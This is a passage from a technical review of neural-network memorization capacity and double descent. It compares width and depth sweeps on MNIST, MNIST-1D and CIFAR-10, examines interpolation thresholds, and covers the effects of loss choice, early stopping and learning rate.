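Batch size may also have contributed to the steep rise in the short runs. The team used batches of half the training set, capped at 1,024 examples, so networks with more than 2,048 training examples trained on each one fewer times. Over a million steps, a network trains on each example 500,000 times if the set has 2,048 examples or fewer, but only about 51,000 times if it has 20,000.

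Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how quickly the training time grows. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on random labels until accuracy reached 99%. They first estimated each network's capacity, the most label information it could store. If a training set takes up a fraction c of that capacity, the time to memorize it is approximately

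epochs = 12 × e^(11.1c)

The formula holds when the labels fill between 2% and 51% of the network's capacity. Filling 30% takes about 340 epochs, and filling 50% takes about 3,100. A network 40% smaller can therefore memorize the same labels if it trains about nine times as long.

Hyperparameter tuning can matter as much as training time. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a given number of random facts. The required width grew roughly as the number of facts to the 0.75 power when they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, but only logarithmically when they also tuned the weight penalty and learning-rate schedule. The figure of 2.85 examples per parameter is therefore specific to one training procedure, even though Geiger and colleagues report that changing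 the optimizer and batch size shifted their threshold only slightly.

### Labels that follow a rule need fewer parameters

The team's synthetic labels were all random, so they used MNIST digits to see the effect of a learnable pattern, labeling each image by whether its digit was even or odd. With all 784 pixels as input, most of the weights would have been in the first layer, so they reduced each image to its ten principal components, the combinations of pixels that vary most across the data. Test accuracy still exceeded 90%.

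Far fewer parameters were enough to fit the images. The team trained a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, or about 3,900 usable parameters, on between 31,000 and 68,000 images. The jump fell within this range, so the network could fit between 8 and 17 images per parameter. At the jump, there were about 0.5 unsatisfied images per parameter instead of 0.75. The required number of parameters grew more slowly than n, and the team could not tell whether it would level off. Networks with one, three and five hidden layers again had nearly the same threshold, especially on larger training sets.

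*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a solvable linear model to show why a pattern in the labels makes them easier to fit. A fraction of the labels is random, and the rest follow a rule. Under hinge loss, the classifier can fit two examples per parameter if all the labels are random. This number grows without limit as the random fraction shrinks, eventually as the fraction to the power −1/3, so cutting an already small fraction to an eighth roughly doubles the number. Under squared loss, the limit is one example per parameter regardless of the random fraction. Adding label noise should therefore move the interpolation threshold towards larger models under hinge loss but not under squared loss, at least in linear models.

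The structure of the inputs may also matter. No small synthetic experiment has separated its effect from that of label structure, and the evidence from larger image classifiers conflicts. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, measured how wide a convolutional network must be to fit subsets of n CIFAR-10 images. With the batch size and learning rate fixed, the required width grew as n to the power 0.2–0.4 for true labels, about 0.4 for random labels, and 0.5–0.7 when they replaced the images with random pixels. The parameter count grows roughly as the square of the width, so a power of 0.5 means that the number of parameters needed is roughly proportional to n.

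In Attri and Guth's experiments, random inputs were the hardest to memorize. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found instead that replacing images with Gaussian noise let both convolutional and fully connected networks fit more examples. They suggest that random points are easier to separate because they are far apart in high dimensions. Training length may explain the disagreement. Attri and Guth stopped after 100 epochs and saw unstable training on random pixels, while Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained each network until they had verified that it was at a minimum.

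### Later measurements of size and depth

Later work on transformers mostly supports a threshold proportional to the parameter count. A random two-class label carries one bit, so 2.85 examples per parameter is also 2.85 bits per parameter, which can be compared with results from networks trained on other random data. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that capacity scales roughly with the number of parameters, and Song and Ye also found a nearly linear relationship.

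| Source | Networks | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Geiger and colleagues | Fully connected | about 2.85 |
| *How much do language models memorize?* | Transformers | 3.5–3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | One-layer transformers, 1,560 facts or more | 2.04–2.19 |
| Song and Ye | Two-layer transformers | about 0.79 |

The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the first and third rows require a perfect fit and the other two measure the most information stored from any training set. The result of Basareh and colleagues also depends on what counts as a parameter. Their network for 49,920 facts was about 19 units wide, with some 4,600 parameters in its processing layer. The other 99% were in a table holding one list of numbers for each entity. Capacity is roughly proportional to size only if the parameter count includes this table.

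The same rule may fail even for small ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025), the number of examples such a network could fit grew in proportion to the number of inputs, as parameter counting predicts. But when the width rose from 50 to 400 neurons with 30 inputs, the number of examples grew less than in proportion to the width. Training time was limited, so this may be another effect of stopping early.

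The evidence on depth is less consistent. Basareh and colleagues kept the width at 8 and increased the number of transformer layers from 1 to 16. Each layer added the same number of parameters, but capacity grew more slowly than the parameter count, either logarithmically or as about the 0.65 power of the number of layers. On the power-law fit, 16 layers store about six times as many facts as one. However, a longer limit on training steps might have raised the deeper networks' capacity, because a typical successful run used 51% of the allowed steps with one layer and between 77% and 91% with more.

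Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that adding layers to convolutional networks and vision transformers increased the number of images they could fit by more than adding the same number of parameters through width, even with random labels. No small synthetic experiment makes this comparison for those architectures. Geiger and colleagues had suggested that depth might help only in architectures that exploit structure in the data, such as convolutional ones. That doesn't easily explain an advantage on random labels, which have no structure to exploit, although the images do. For fully connected networks, the finding that depth makes no difference still rests mainly on the original experiments, which went no deeper than five hidden layers in the runs near N = 8,000 and on MNIST.

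In principle, deeper networks could memorize the same data with far fewer parameters. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, proved that when the input dimension is fixed and the points aren't too close together, a ReLU network of width h and depth L can memorize any labels for n points with h²L² of order n, for suitable choices of h and L. A deep network has roughly h²L parameters, so it needs on the order of n/L of them, and doubling the depth halves that number.

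The proof constructs the weights explicitly. The network projects the inputs onto a line and divides them into blocks. It stores each block's positions as one long binary number and its labels as another, and later layers extract the digits to find the right label. Gradient descent from random weights is unlikely to find such weights, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic could not represent the long numbers. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist for networks far smaller than the measured threshold, so a trained network can fail to fit its data even when other weights would fit it.

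## Width experiments on small classification tasks

Experiments with random labels show when a network can fit its training data, but measuring how well it predicts requires a task with a learnable rule. In a width sweep on such a task, the experimenter trains networks of increasing width on the same examples, at a fixed depth, and measures their loss or error on unseen examples.

### MNIST-1D and the choice of loss

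MNIST-1D has n = 4,000 training examples in K = 10 classes. In 2020, Greydanus reported that test loss on this task peaks when the number of parameters N is about n under cross-entropy and about nK under squared loss. With one hidden layer, the peaks should therefore lie at widths of about 78 and 784. An experimenter who used squared loss and stopped at a width of 400 would see the test loss fall and then rise, and might conclude that larger networks are worse. With cross-entropy, the same range of widths would include the second descent.

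Singh, Lucchi and colleagues (2022), in *Phenomenology of Double Descent in Finite-Width Neural Networks*, found the same peak under squared loss. They trained ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers on MNIST-1D for 5,000 epochs of stochastic gradient descent, and averaged the results over five random seeds. At both depths, test loss peaked at about N = nK.

They also measured the curvature of the training loss at each network's final parameters. A network with N parameters has N independent directions in which its parameters can move, each with its own curvature. The smallest nonzero curvature dropped towards zero at the widths where test loss was highest. Adding one training example shifts the parameters along each direction by an amount inversely proportional to the curvature there, so near the peak a single example can change the network drastically. In linear regression, the curvatures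 are proportional to the squared singular values, so this is the same effect as in the solvable models. Computing every curvature takes time proportional to N³, which limited the experiment to small networks.

The number of curved directions also predicts the threshold better than N does. Duplicate examples and redundant features do not increase that number. Singh and colleagues could move the threshold of a linear regression by changing how redundant its data were.

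Under cross-entropy, counting constraints predicts the wrong location for the peak. With ten classes, this loss converts the outputs into ten probabilities that add up to 1, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Adding the same number to all ten outputs doesn't change the probabilities, so each example constrains only nine combinations of outputs. That would put the peak at N = 36,000, or a width of about 706, instead of 78. Singh and colleagues point out that these constraints weaken during training. Once a network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, small changes to its outputs barely affect the loss.

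Memory capacity gives a closer estimate of the threshold. For random two-class labels, Geiger and colleagues measured a threshold at about N = 0.35n, or 2.85 bits per parameter. A random ten-class label carries about 3.3 bits, so at the same capacity 4,000 of them would need about 4,700 parameters, or a width of 91. If the two-class figure carries over to ten classes, N is close to n at the threshold partly because the task happens to have ten classes.

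### Test loss explodes while test error barely moves

Singh and colleagues also ran a cross-entropy sweep, training networks with one hidden layer for 40,000 epochs. The plot isn't labeled with its dataset, although most of their experiments use MNIST-1D. Test loss rose sharply at about N = n, but test error had only a slight peak.

The training loss helps explain the difference. Near the threshold, it rounded to exactly zero, while networks beyond the threshold still had a training loss above 0.00001 after 80,000 epochs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cross-entropy on an example rounds to zero only when the output for the correct class exceeds the others by about 17. A test example misclassified by the same margin has a loss of about 17, compared with 2.3 when all ten classes get equal probability. A few such mistakes can raise the average loss a great deal without changing the error much.

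The test loss of linear classifiers also peaks near the size where the classes become separable. But a linear classifier with a tiny margin should reduce its training loss more slowly than one with a wide margin, and these networks did the opposite. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that near the threshold, stochastic gradient descent finds points where the loss is flat in every direction, and that extra width prevents or delays this.

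Test error can also have a clear peak. Greydanus and Kobak adapted an MNIST-1D experiment from Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning* and added 15% label noise. Test error peaked at about 50 neurons, where training error reached zero, and fell again in wider networks. Here they locate the threshold by training error and do not repeat the earlier rule about n and nK.

They give the width of "the hidden layer" but no parameter count. A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons has 2,560 parameters, and one with two such layers has 5,110. Both counts are within a factor of two of n and far below nK = 40,000, so the result is consistent with what Greydanus reported for cross-entropy. The label noise may well have made the peak in error more visible, but fully connected networks make many mistakes on this task even when trained on clean labels, so a peak could be visible without noise.

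### Labels from a teacher network

A teacher network can supply rules of different complexity, whereas the rule in MNIST-1D is always about equally hard to learn. Spigler and colleagues report that in Advani and Saxe's 2017 teacher experiment, test error peaked sharply as the student network grew. When Advani and Saxe stopped training early, the peak disappeared and larger students always did better.

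Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, varied the size of the teacher. They wanted to label random Gaussian inputs with a rule about as complex as the one behind MNIST. To find a suitable teacher, they did the following:

1. They trained networks with one hidden layer of increasing width on MNIST. The neurons squared their total inputs instead of applying a ReLU.
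2. They plotted test loss against size and chose the width at the bottom of the first descent, which was nine neurons.
3. They trained a network of that width on MNIST and used it to label the Gaussian inputs.
4. They trained students of different sizes on the newly labeled inputs and plotted the students' test loss.

With the smallest teacher, the students' loss showed double descent, and the first descent ended at roughly the same student size as for MNIST. With teachers of 50 and 500 neurons, it ended at larger student sizes. With 784 inputs and ten outputs, the three teachers have about 7,000, 40,000 and 400,000 parameters.

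This matches the linear models, in which the first descent lasts as long as each new feature adds more signal than variance. A larger student has more to learn from a complex rule, so the descent lasts longer. The best size below the threshold therefore depends on the rule as well as the number of training examples.

### The peak follows the measured threshold

In most of these sweeps, the evidence linking the peak to the threshold is that they are close together for one training set. Spigler and colleagues tested the link more thoroughly by varying the size of the training set. They returned to their MNIST parity task and trained networks with five hidden layers on 10,000, 20,000 and 50,000 images, using hinge loss and 500,000 steps. The width h ranged from 1 to 3,000. These networks have N = 4h² + 16h + 1 parameters, so the smallest had 21 and the largest about 36 million.

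For all three training sets, test error fell as width increased, rose to a sharp peak, and then fell slowly up to the widest networks. The peak moved to larger networks as the training set grew. When the team divided N by the threshold they had measured for each training set, the three peaks lined up.

The threshold in these experiments is far below N = n. The team's networks could fit 8 to 17 images per parameter, which puts the threshold for 50,000 images at a width of roughly 25 to 38. One parameter per image would require a width of about 110. The peak therefore tracked the network size at which training succeeded, which is much smaller than parameter counting would predict.

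Test error peaked even though the team used the true parity labels. This may be because the network received only ten principal components of each image. The detail left out may act like label noise, as missing features do in linear regression. The pattern was similar with two hidden layers.

### Early stopping removes the peak

Spigler and colleagues also recorded test error throughout training. In networks much smaller or larger than the threshold, the final error was only slightly above the lowest error during training. Near the threshold, the error fell and then rose substantially. When they plotted each network's lowest error instead of its final error, the peak disappeared.

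So a network at the threshold passes through parameters with low test loss, but its test loss rises later as it fits the last training examples. At this size, few parameter settings fit all the training examples, and reaching one can require large changes to the rest of the function. A much larger network fits the same examples with smaller changes, and under hinge loss it also finishes training sooner.

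The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of early stopping, because the team used the test images to choose the best stopping point. In practice, an engineer would have to use a separate validation set and would sometimes stop at a slightly worse point. This bias is unlikely to explain why the gap is large near the threshold and small everywhere else, since the team chose the stopping point the same way at every size.

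Averaging several networks also removes the peak. Spigler and colleagues report that in their follow-up work, performance with averaging was best near the threshold. Averaging reduces variance but not bias, so much of the peak must come from variance, as in linear regression.

If a width sweep stops training after a fixed number of epochs, networks near the threshold may not have reached the stage where further training raises test loss, and the peak will look smaller than it would after longer training. The peak may not appear if the experimenter selects each network's best checkpoint.

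### When test error falls without a peak

Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, varied the width of a network with one hidden layer from 2 to 10,000 ReLU neurons on full MNIST images. They used class-balanced training sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 60,000 images. They trained with full-batch AdamW and no explicit regularization until training converged or training error reached zero. For every training set, test error fell steadily as width increased.

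Karakasis and Sidiropoulos explain that ten or fewer neurons were enough to fit each training set, so the sweep covers only the second descent. This is convincing for the smallest set, which has 100 images, because a network of width h on this task has 795h + 10 parameters, or 1,600 with only two neurons. It is less convincing for the set of 60,000 images. If the threshold there is near ten neurons, several widths in the sweep lie below it, and test error should have begun to rise toward a peak at those widths.

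The stopping rule is another possible explanation. Training ends as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, so its margins and confidence don't increase further. This is a milder form of early stopping than choosing the best moment to stop. The task may also matter. Fully connected networks classify more than 99% of MNIST test images correctly, so there is little label noise or unexplained detail to magnify.

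A peak can still appear on MNIST under squared loss. In *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*, Kim, Sun and Liang (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images and plotted squared loss on 10,000 test images. The second descent began at a width of about 50, where the network has 39,760 parameters, just under nK = 40,000. This result doesn't conflict with the other MNIST experiment, because that one measured classification error.

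Only one of the sweeps so far comes with a description of both quantities:

| Source | Task | Peak in test loss | Peak in test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | MNIST-1D, squared loss | Near N = nK | |
| Singh and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Very large, near N = n | Slight |
| Greydanus and Kobak | MNIST-1D, 15% label noise | | Near 50 neurons |
| Shi and colleagues | Gaussian inputs, teacher's labels | Yes | |
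| Spigler and colleagues | MNIST parity, hinge loss | | At the measured threshold |
| Kim and colleagues | 4,000 MNIST images | Near N = nK | |
| Karakasis and Sidiropoulos | 100 to 60,000 MNIST images | | None |

The table suggests that test loss peaks more reliably than test error. Test error peaked clearly when the labels were noisy or the inputs left out useful detail, and only slightly or not at all otherwise. However, these experiments also differ in loss function, task and stopping rule, so they can't isolate the effect of noise.

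None of these sweeps varies label noise alone, but Nakkiran and colleagues did so with larger image classifiers and found that noise makes the peak higher. Singh and colleagues offer an explanation based on their lower bound on test loss, which has a term that divides the size of the network's mistakes on new examples by the smallest curvature. Label noise makes the mistakes larger, and dividing by the tiny curvature near the threshold magnifies them. A penalty on the weights adds a constant to every curvature, which keeps them all away from zero, so the peak shrinks or disappears.

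### A late rise that depended on the learning rate

In the parity experiments, test error kept falling up to the widest networks. In the MNIST sweep of Kim and colleagues, the second descent ended at a width of about 1,000, and test loss then rose again. They investigated this late rise by retraining a network with 5,000 hidden neurons. The training loss was zero to three decimal places in every run, but the test loss varied by a factor of ten:

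| Learning rate | Epochs | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4,000 | 0.523 |
| 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.515 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.497 |
| 0.01 | 4,000 | 0.048 |

Training for 25 times as long reduced the test loss by only 5%. Raising the learning rate tenfold reduced it by 91% in the original number of epochs and eliminated the late rise. Kim and colleagues also report that wide networks were much more sensitive to the learning rate than narrower ones.

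The higher learning rate did more than speed up training. If the steps are small enough, gradient descent should follow almost the same path when it takes ten times as many steps of a tenth the size. The second and fourth runs in the table differ in this way, but their test losses are 0.515 and 0.048. The larger steps must have led the network to a different solution. Gradient descent with large steps may be unable to settle where the loss curves sharply, or the large steps may amplify the randomness of the batches. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the table.

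Kim and colleagues attribute the late rise to the first layer's failure to learn useful features. They extracted the features that the 5,000-neuron network had learned in each run and found that only the run with the higher learning rate had learned good ones. They also froze the first layer at random values and trained only the output weights of networks with 4,000 to 8,000 neurons. These networks fitted the training images perfectly but had very large test losses.

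The frozen networks are weaker evidence than they seem. Very wide random-features networks can predict well when their output weights are close to the minimum-norm solution, as in Mei and Montanari's model. Gradient descent finds that solution if the output weights start at zero, but Kim and colleagues started them at random values with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 8,000 neurons and 4,000 images, gradient descent can change each output's weights along at most 4,000 of 8,000 directions. The random values in the remaining directions do not change, and they add noise to every prediction. This noise grows with the square root of the width, so starting weights of a fixed size could produce a late rise on their own.

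The same may be true of the fully trained networks if a low learning rate leaves them close to their starting weights. Scaling the starting weights down as the width grows would test this explanation.

Kim and colleagues also compared three widths on synthetic data, although the task was regression, not classification. They generated the labels with a teacher network that had 20 inputs and two hidden layers of five neurons, and added a little noise. With 500 training examples, the squared test loss, averaged over five datasets, was 0.05 for students of width 5, 0.08 at width 10, and 0.21 at width 1,000. With 50,000 examples, all three had a loss of 0.01. Three widths are too few to locate a peak or a second descent, but in this experiment the widest network did worst when data were scarce, and the disadvantage disappeared with more data.

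### The final ascent under heavy label noise

Very noisy training labels can also make test loss rise again after the second descent as networks get wider. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (Xue, 2024) calls this the final ascent. Its experiments include ReLU networks on MNIST and much larger image classifiers.

Some common remedies for noisy labels, including larger penalties on the squared weights and training methods designed to resist label noise, made the final ascent worse. But randomly removing some trainable parameters improved predictions, and Xue supports this result with a theoretical analysis. So when labels are noisy, a network with fewer connections can do better than a fully connected one of the same width.

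The linear models also have a late rise, but noise affects it in the opposite way. In the earlier example with the most important features first, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 moves the end of the second descent from about 148 features to about 275. If the noise variance is 10 or more, the loss keeps falling as features are added. More features help against noise in that model because they spread its effect over more weights.

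The final ascent therefore needs a different explanation from the late rise in linear regression. It also differs from the late rise on MNIST, which appeared without added label noise and disappeared when Kim and colleagues changed the learning rate. A sweep that ends soon after the second descent begins would miss all three rises.

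## Depth experiments: adding layers instead of neurons

The result of a depth sweep depends heavily on what else changes when the experimenter adds a layer.

The simplest design keeps the width fixed, so depth and the parameter count N grow together. If the shallowest network can't fit its training data and the deepest can, the sweep crosses the interpolation threshold. Only a sweep that starts below the threshold can show a full double descent in depth. However, this design can't separate the effect of adding layers from the effect of adding parameters.

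To separate the effect of depth from that of N, an experimenter can make the network narrower as it gets deeper, so that N stays the same. Any change in test loss must then come from the network's shape. The threshold for random labels depends mainly on N and hardly at all on depth, so these networks should all lie on the same side of it, and the sweep should show no double descent.

Many depth experiments add layers to networks that already fit all their training data. These networks are past the interpolation threshold, where extra width usually lowers test loss, and the experiments test whether extra depth does the same. If test loss falls and then rises, the curve resembles the classical U, but the rise can't be the climb towards the interpolation peak because the whole curve lies beyond the threshold.

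### Crossing the threshold with neurons or with layers

A hypothetical calculation illustrates how differently width and depth approach the threshold. Suppose the training set has 2,000 randomly labeled points with ten inputs, and the network has one output. The networks of Geiger and colleagues could fit about 2.85 such examples per parameter. If the same ratio holds here, the threshold is near N = 700 parameters.

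| Sweep | Last network below the threshold | First network above it |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, increasing width | Width 20 (661 parameters) | Width 21 (715) |
| Width 5, adding layers | 22 layers (691) | 23 layers (721) |
| Width 10, adding layers | 6 layers (671) | 7 layers (781) |
| Width 20, adding layers | 2 layers (661) | 3 layers (1,081) |
| Width 30, adding layers | 1 layer (361) | 2 layers (1,291) |

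At width 10, each new layer adds 110 parameters, so the sweep includes several networks below the threshold. At width 30, a single extra layer raises the parameter count from half the threshold to nearly twice it, so the sweep could miss the peak. At width 59 or more, a network with one hidden layer is already past the threshold, so adding layers only shows how test loss changes beyond it.

For a sweep at fixed N, one hidden layer of 58 neurons (697 parameters) could stand against four layers of 13 (703).

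Geiger and colleagues measured the ratio in networks more than ten times this size, so it may not hold here. Redundancy also matters more in small networks, because the one redundant parameter per hidden neuron adds up to 9% of the parameters in the seven-layer network but less than 3% in the networks they measured. The real crossing could easily be a neuron or a layer away from the one in the table.

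Narrow layers give the finest steps but are the hardest to train. If the biases start at zero and the starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, each ReLU neuron has an even chance of outputting zero on a given input. In a layer of five neurons, all five output zero with probability 1/32, and every later layer then outputs zero as well. With 23 such layers, the chance that this happens for a given input is about 52%. With seven layers of ten neurons, it is less than 1%.

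### When training difficulty looks like overfitting

Even if the signal keeps a reasonable size through all the layers, the gradient may become too small or too large. The gradient for an early layer is roughly a product with one factor for each layer above it. If every factor is about 0.9, 50 layers shrink the gradient to 0.5% of its size, and the early layers barely train. If every factor is about 1.1, the gradient grows 117-fold, and the training steps become too large. After a fixed number of steps, a deep network may therefore have a higher training loss than a shallow one, and its test loss will usually be higher too, which looks like overfitting on a plot of test loss alone.

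In *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues (2021) trained fully connected networks of width 500 on 1,000 MNIST images, with depths from 2 to 10 and a fixed learning rate of 0.01. Test error rose with depth, and the deepest network still performed poorly after 10,000 steps of gradient descent. Even a network with one hidden layer of this width has 397,510 parameters, about 40 times the 10,000 constraints that 1,000 images and ten outputs impose, so the deeper networks had more than enough. Kuzborskij and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of training deeper networks.

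As in width sweeps, incomplete training can also hide a real peak. The most basic control for both problems is to report the training loss at every depth. At fixed width, the lowest achievable training loss can't rise with depth, because a deeper network can always copy a shallower one. If the measured training loss does rise, the training procedure is at fault. In a plain ReLU network, the new layer can copy its inputs unchanged because the outputs of the ReLU layer before it are never negative. In a residual network, where each block of layers adds a correction to its own input, the new block can output zero. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this fact in its proof that an extra block can improve predictions. The training-loss check doesn't work at fixed N, because the deeper network is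 also narrower and may be unable to copy the shallower one.

Depth experiments also need to control for the learning rate. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) trained networks with one hidden layer on only 100 MNIST images. When they used the same learning rate at every width, the variance of the predictions followed a U-shaped curve. When they tuned the learning rate for each width on separate validation images, variance fell steadily as the networks widened. They attribute the difference to a single learning rate suiting some network sizes and not others. Similarly, a higher learning rate removed the late rise in Kim and colleagues' width sweep. Depth changes the size of the gradients directly, so a depth sweep at one learning rate is probably even more prone to this problem.

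### The same depth, the same training loss and different test error

Another control is to train every network until it reaches the same training loss. Neal and colleagues did this in what may be the most informative depth experiment on fully connected networks. They fixed the width, varied the depth, and continued training until the training loss was 0.00005 and the training error was zero. They repeated the sweep with three kinds of network:

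| Network | Test error as depth increased |
|---|---|
| Plain | Lowest at 3 layers, then rose quickly |
| Skip connections around every two layers | Lowest at 21 layers, then rose noticeably |
| Special starting weights | Rose by only about 0.1% between 25 and 200 layers |

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which gives the gradient a shorter route back. The special starting weights give the network a property called dynamical isometry, which means that at the start of training the network as a whole neither stretches nor shrinks a small change in its input, in any direction. This prevents the runaway products described above.

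Neither change adds parameters, so at a given depth the three kinds of network have the same N. All of them also fit the training data equally well. The rapid rise in the plain networks therefore can't be due to parameter count alone. Equal training loss isn't a sufficient control either, because the networks reached different solutions that fit the same examples, and those of the plain deep networks were worse.

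Neal and colleagues also measured bias and variance. Adding useful capacity should lower a network's bias, so they treated falling bias as a sign that a sweep was working properly. Bias did not fall steadily with depth in the plain networks or those with skip connections, and they concluded that something other than capacity was affecting the results. With the special starting weights, bias fell steadily while variance rose slowly. In the plain networks, variance grew roughly in proportion to depth.

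The paper doesn't name the dataset used in the depth experiments, but all its other classification tasks use images. All the networks had fitted their training data, so the sweeps could not show what happens at the interpolation threshold.

### Image classifiers that fit their data at every depth

No small synthetic experiment found so far checks whether test loss keeps falling as layers are added past the threshold, so the best evidence comes from larger image classifiers. In *Increasing Depth Leads to U-Shaped Test Risk in Over-parameterized Convolutional Networks* (2021), Nichani, Radhakrishnan and Uhler trained ResNets with 10 to 100 layers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet is a convolutional network, meaning that it slides small filters across an image, and it has connections that skip over pairs of layers. Its width here is the number of filters in each layer of its first stage.

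The depth experiments used networks of width 16, 32 and 64, each trained on squared loss for 500 epochs to a training loss close to zero. At all three widths, adding layers lowered test loss up to a certain depth and raised it beyond that. Widening the networks lowered test error on the same task, so depth and width had opposite effects past the threshold in these networks. Test loss also rose with depth in a smaller experiment with 5,000 training images.

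The position of the new layers may have contributed to the rise. A ResNet has four stages, and each stage has twice as many filters per layer as the one before. Beyond 30 layers, Nichani and colleagues put every additional layer into the third stage. In a direct comparison, adding layers to the third stage gave worse results than adding them to the first. They suggest that a layer in a later stage increases the network's effective depth more. But a typical third-stage layer also has 16 times as many parameters as a first-stage layer, so the comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

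Enlarging the filters, which adds parameters without adding layers, also raised test loss. This suggests that the harm is not unique to depth. Adding more filters helped, while adding more layers hurt past a certain point.

In the narrowest ResNets, with a width of 8, test loss instead fell with depth and then levelled off. Training loss had still not reached zero at the greatest depths, so by that measure the whole sweep stayed below the threshold.

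### Convolutional sweeps that cross the threshold

Nichani and colleagues came closer to a full test by using simpler convolutional networks without skip connections. They trained networks with 16 filters per layer to distinguish 2, 5 or 10 classes of CIFAR-10 images, using cross-entropy loss. The shallowest networks could not fit the training images, but on the two- and five-class tasks, training accuracy rose to 100% as depth increased.

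As depth increased, test accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. On these two tasks, it kept falling after the networks had reached the threshold where they fit every training image, and there was no second descent in the range of depths tested. Test loss also rose beyond a certain depth. With ten classes, the networks only just reached the threshold, but networks with 32 filters per layer showed the same decline beyond it. Nichani and colleagues found the same pattern on small versions of ImageNet images.

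These sweeps cross the threshold from below but do not show double descent. They are the strongest evidence that adding layers can have a different effect from adding neurons, but the result may not apply directly to small fully connected networks, for two reasons.

The deepest convolutional networks performed about as well as a wide fully connected network trained on the same images, and sometimes worse. Convolutional networks usually do better on images because they combine nearby pixels, but the deeper ones here appear to have lost this advantage.

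Training may also have contributed to the decline past the threshold. Nichani and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best training accuracy, so a failure to fit the images can't explain the decline. But Neal and colleagues showed that plain deep networks can reach worse solutions even when they fit the data perfectly.

### Removing training from the experiment

To rule out training difficulty, Nichani and colleagues also tested convolutional networks of infinite width. If such a network trains on squared loss in very small steps, its predictions match those of a regression based on the neural tangent kernel, a fixed formula for the similarity between two images. Depth is a number in that formula. The regression has a direct solution that requires no learning rate or starting weights.

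The experiment used 250 pictures of planes and 250 of trucks from CIFAR-10. The regression fit all 500 training images exactly at every depth. As depth increased, test loss on new pictures of planes and trucks first fell and then rose. The same pattern appeared in experiments with two, five and ten classes and 100 training images per class.

This is good evidence that depth itself can raise test loss. All these networks have infinitely many parameters, so neither a growing parameter count nor a failure to fit the data can explain the rise. Depth changes which of the many exact fits the regression produces. Nichani and colleagues also derive a U-shaped curve in depth for a linear version of the kernel.

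The result has limits. The experiment still uses images and a convolutional structure, and 500 examples is a small training set for photographs. Infinitely wide networks of this type also don't learn new features during training, whereas finite networks can.

### Depth raises variance while width eventually lowers it

Yang, Yu and colleagues had already compared width and depth on the same image task in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020). They split the CIFAR-10 training set into two halves of 25,000 images and trained a copy of the network on each. They estimated variance from the disagreement between the two copies on test images, then subtracted it from the test loss to get the bias. They repeated this with three random splits.

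As ResNets widened, bias fell steadily, while variance rose to a peak and then fell. The shape of the test-loss curve depended on which of the two was larger. In most experiments, bias was much larger, so test loss kept falling. With added label noise, variance grew and double descent appeared. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer also had a variance peak on MNIST.

Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. The deeper networks generally had lower bias and higher variance. The variance differed by only about 0.01, which was less than the fall in bias, so test loss usually fell with depth. At large widths, the 50-layer network had slightly higher bias than the shallower ones, which the researchers attribute to training difficulty.

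This agrees with Neal and colleagues' earlier finding that adding layers to fully connected networks with the special starting weights reduced bias but increased variance. Since adding width eventually reduces both, a network's variance can't depend on its parameter count alone.

Yang and colleagues expected that very deep networks might do worse once the rise in variance outweighed the fall in bias. Nichani and colleagues later reported a rise in test loss that fits this prediction. Both results can hold if test loss is lowest at an intermediate depth, but three depths are too few to locate that minimum.

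The best depth may also depend on the width and the task. Cheng and colleagues trained ResNets of several widths and depths, with five random starts for each. On CIFAR-10, test loss fell and then rose again at larger depths, and wider networks handled extra depth more reliably. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, test loss did not rise again in the range they tested, but they suggest that the largest depth may have been too small to show a rise. Their plots of test loss do not include training loss, so readers can't tell from them how much of the rise on CIFAR-10 came from poorer training.

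### One hidden layer against three

Kuzborskij and colleagues repeated a width sweep at two depths, training networks with one or three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST images. In one version of the three-layer network, they widened all the hidden layers together. In the other, they widened only the last hidden layer and kept the first two at ten neurons each, which formed a bottleneck.

The depth experiments measured how close the last hidden layer's outputs were to being redundant, using the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the outputs' covariance. This eigenvalue is proportional to the square of the smallest nonzero singular value, which is close to zero at the test loss peak in the linear models.

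In all three networks, the eigenvalue dropped sharply when the last hidden layer reached about 1,000 neurons, one for each training image. The parameter counts at that width differ by a factor of almost 100:

| Network | Parameters with 1,000 neurons in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 795,010 |
| Three hidden layers, all widened | 2,797,010 |
| Three hidden layers, only the last widened | 28,970 |

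So the drop depended on the width of the last hidden layer, not on N. The linear models predict this if only the output layer fits the data. This result doesn't show that the networks first became able to fit the data at that width. With 10,000 constraints, parameter counting would put the threshold for a fully trained one-hidden-layer network at a width of about 13.

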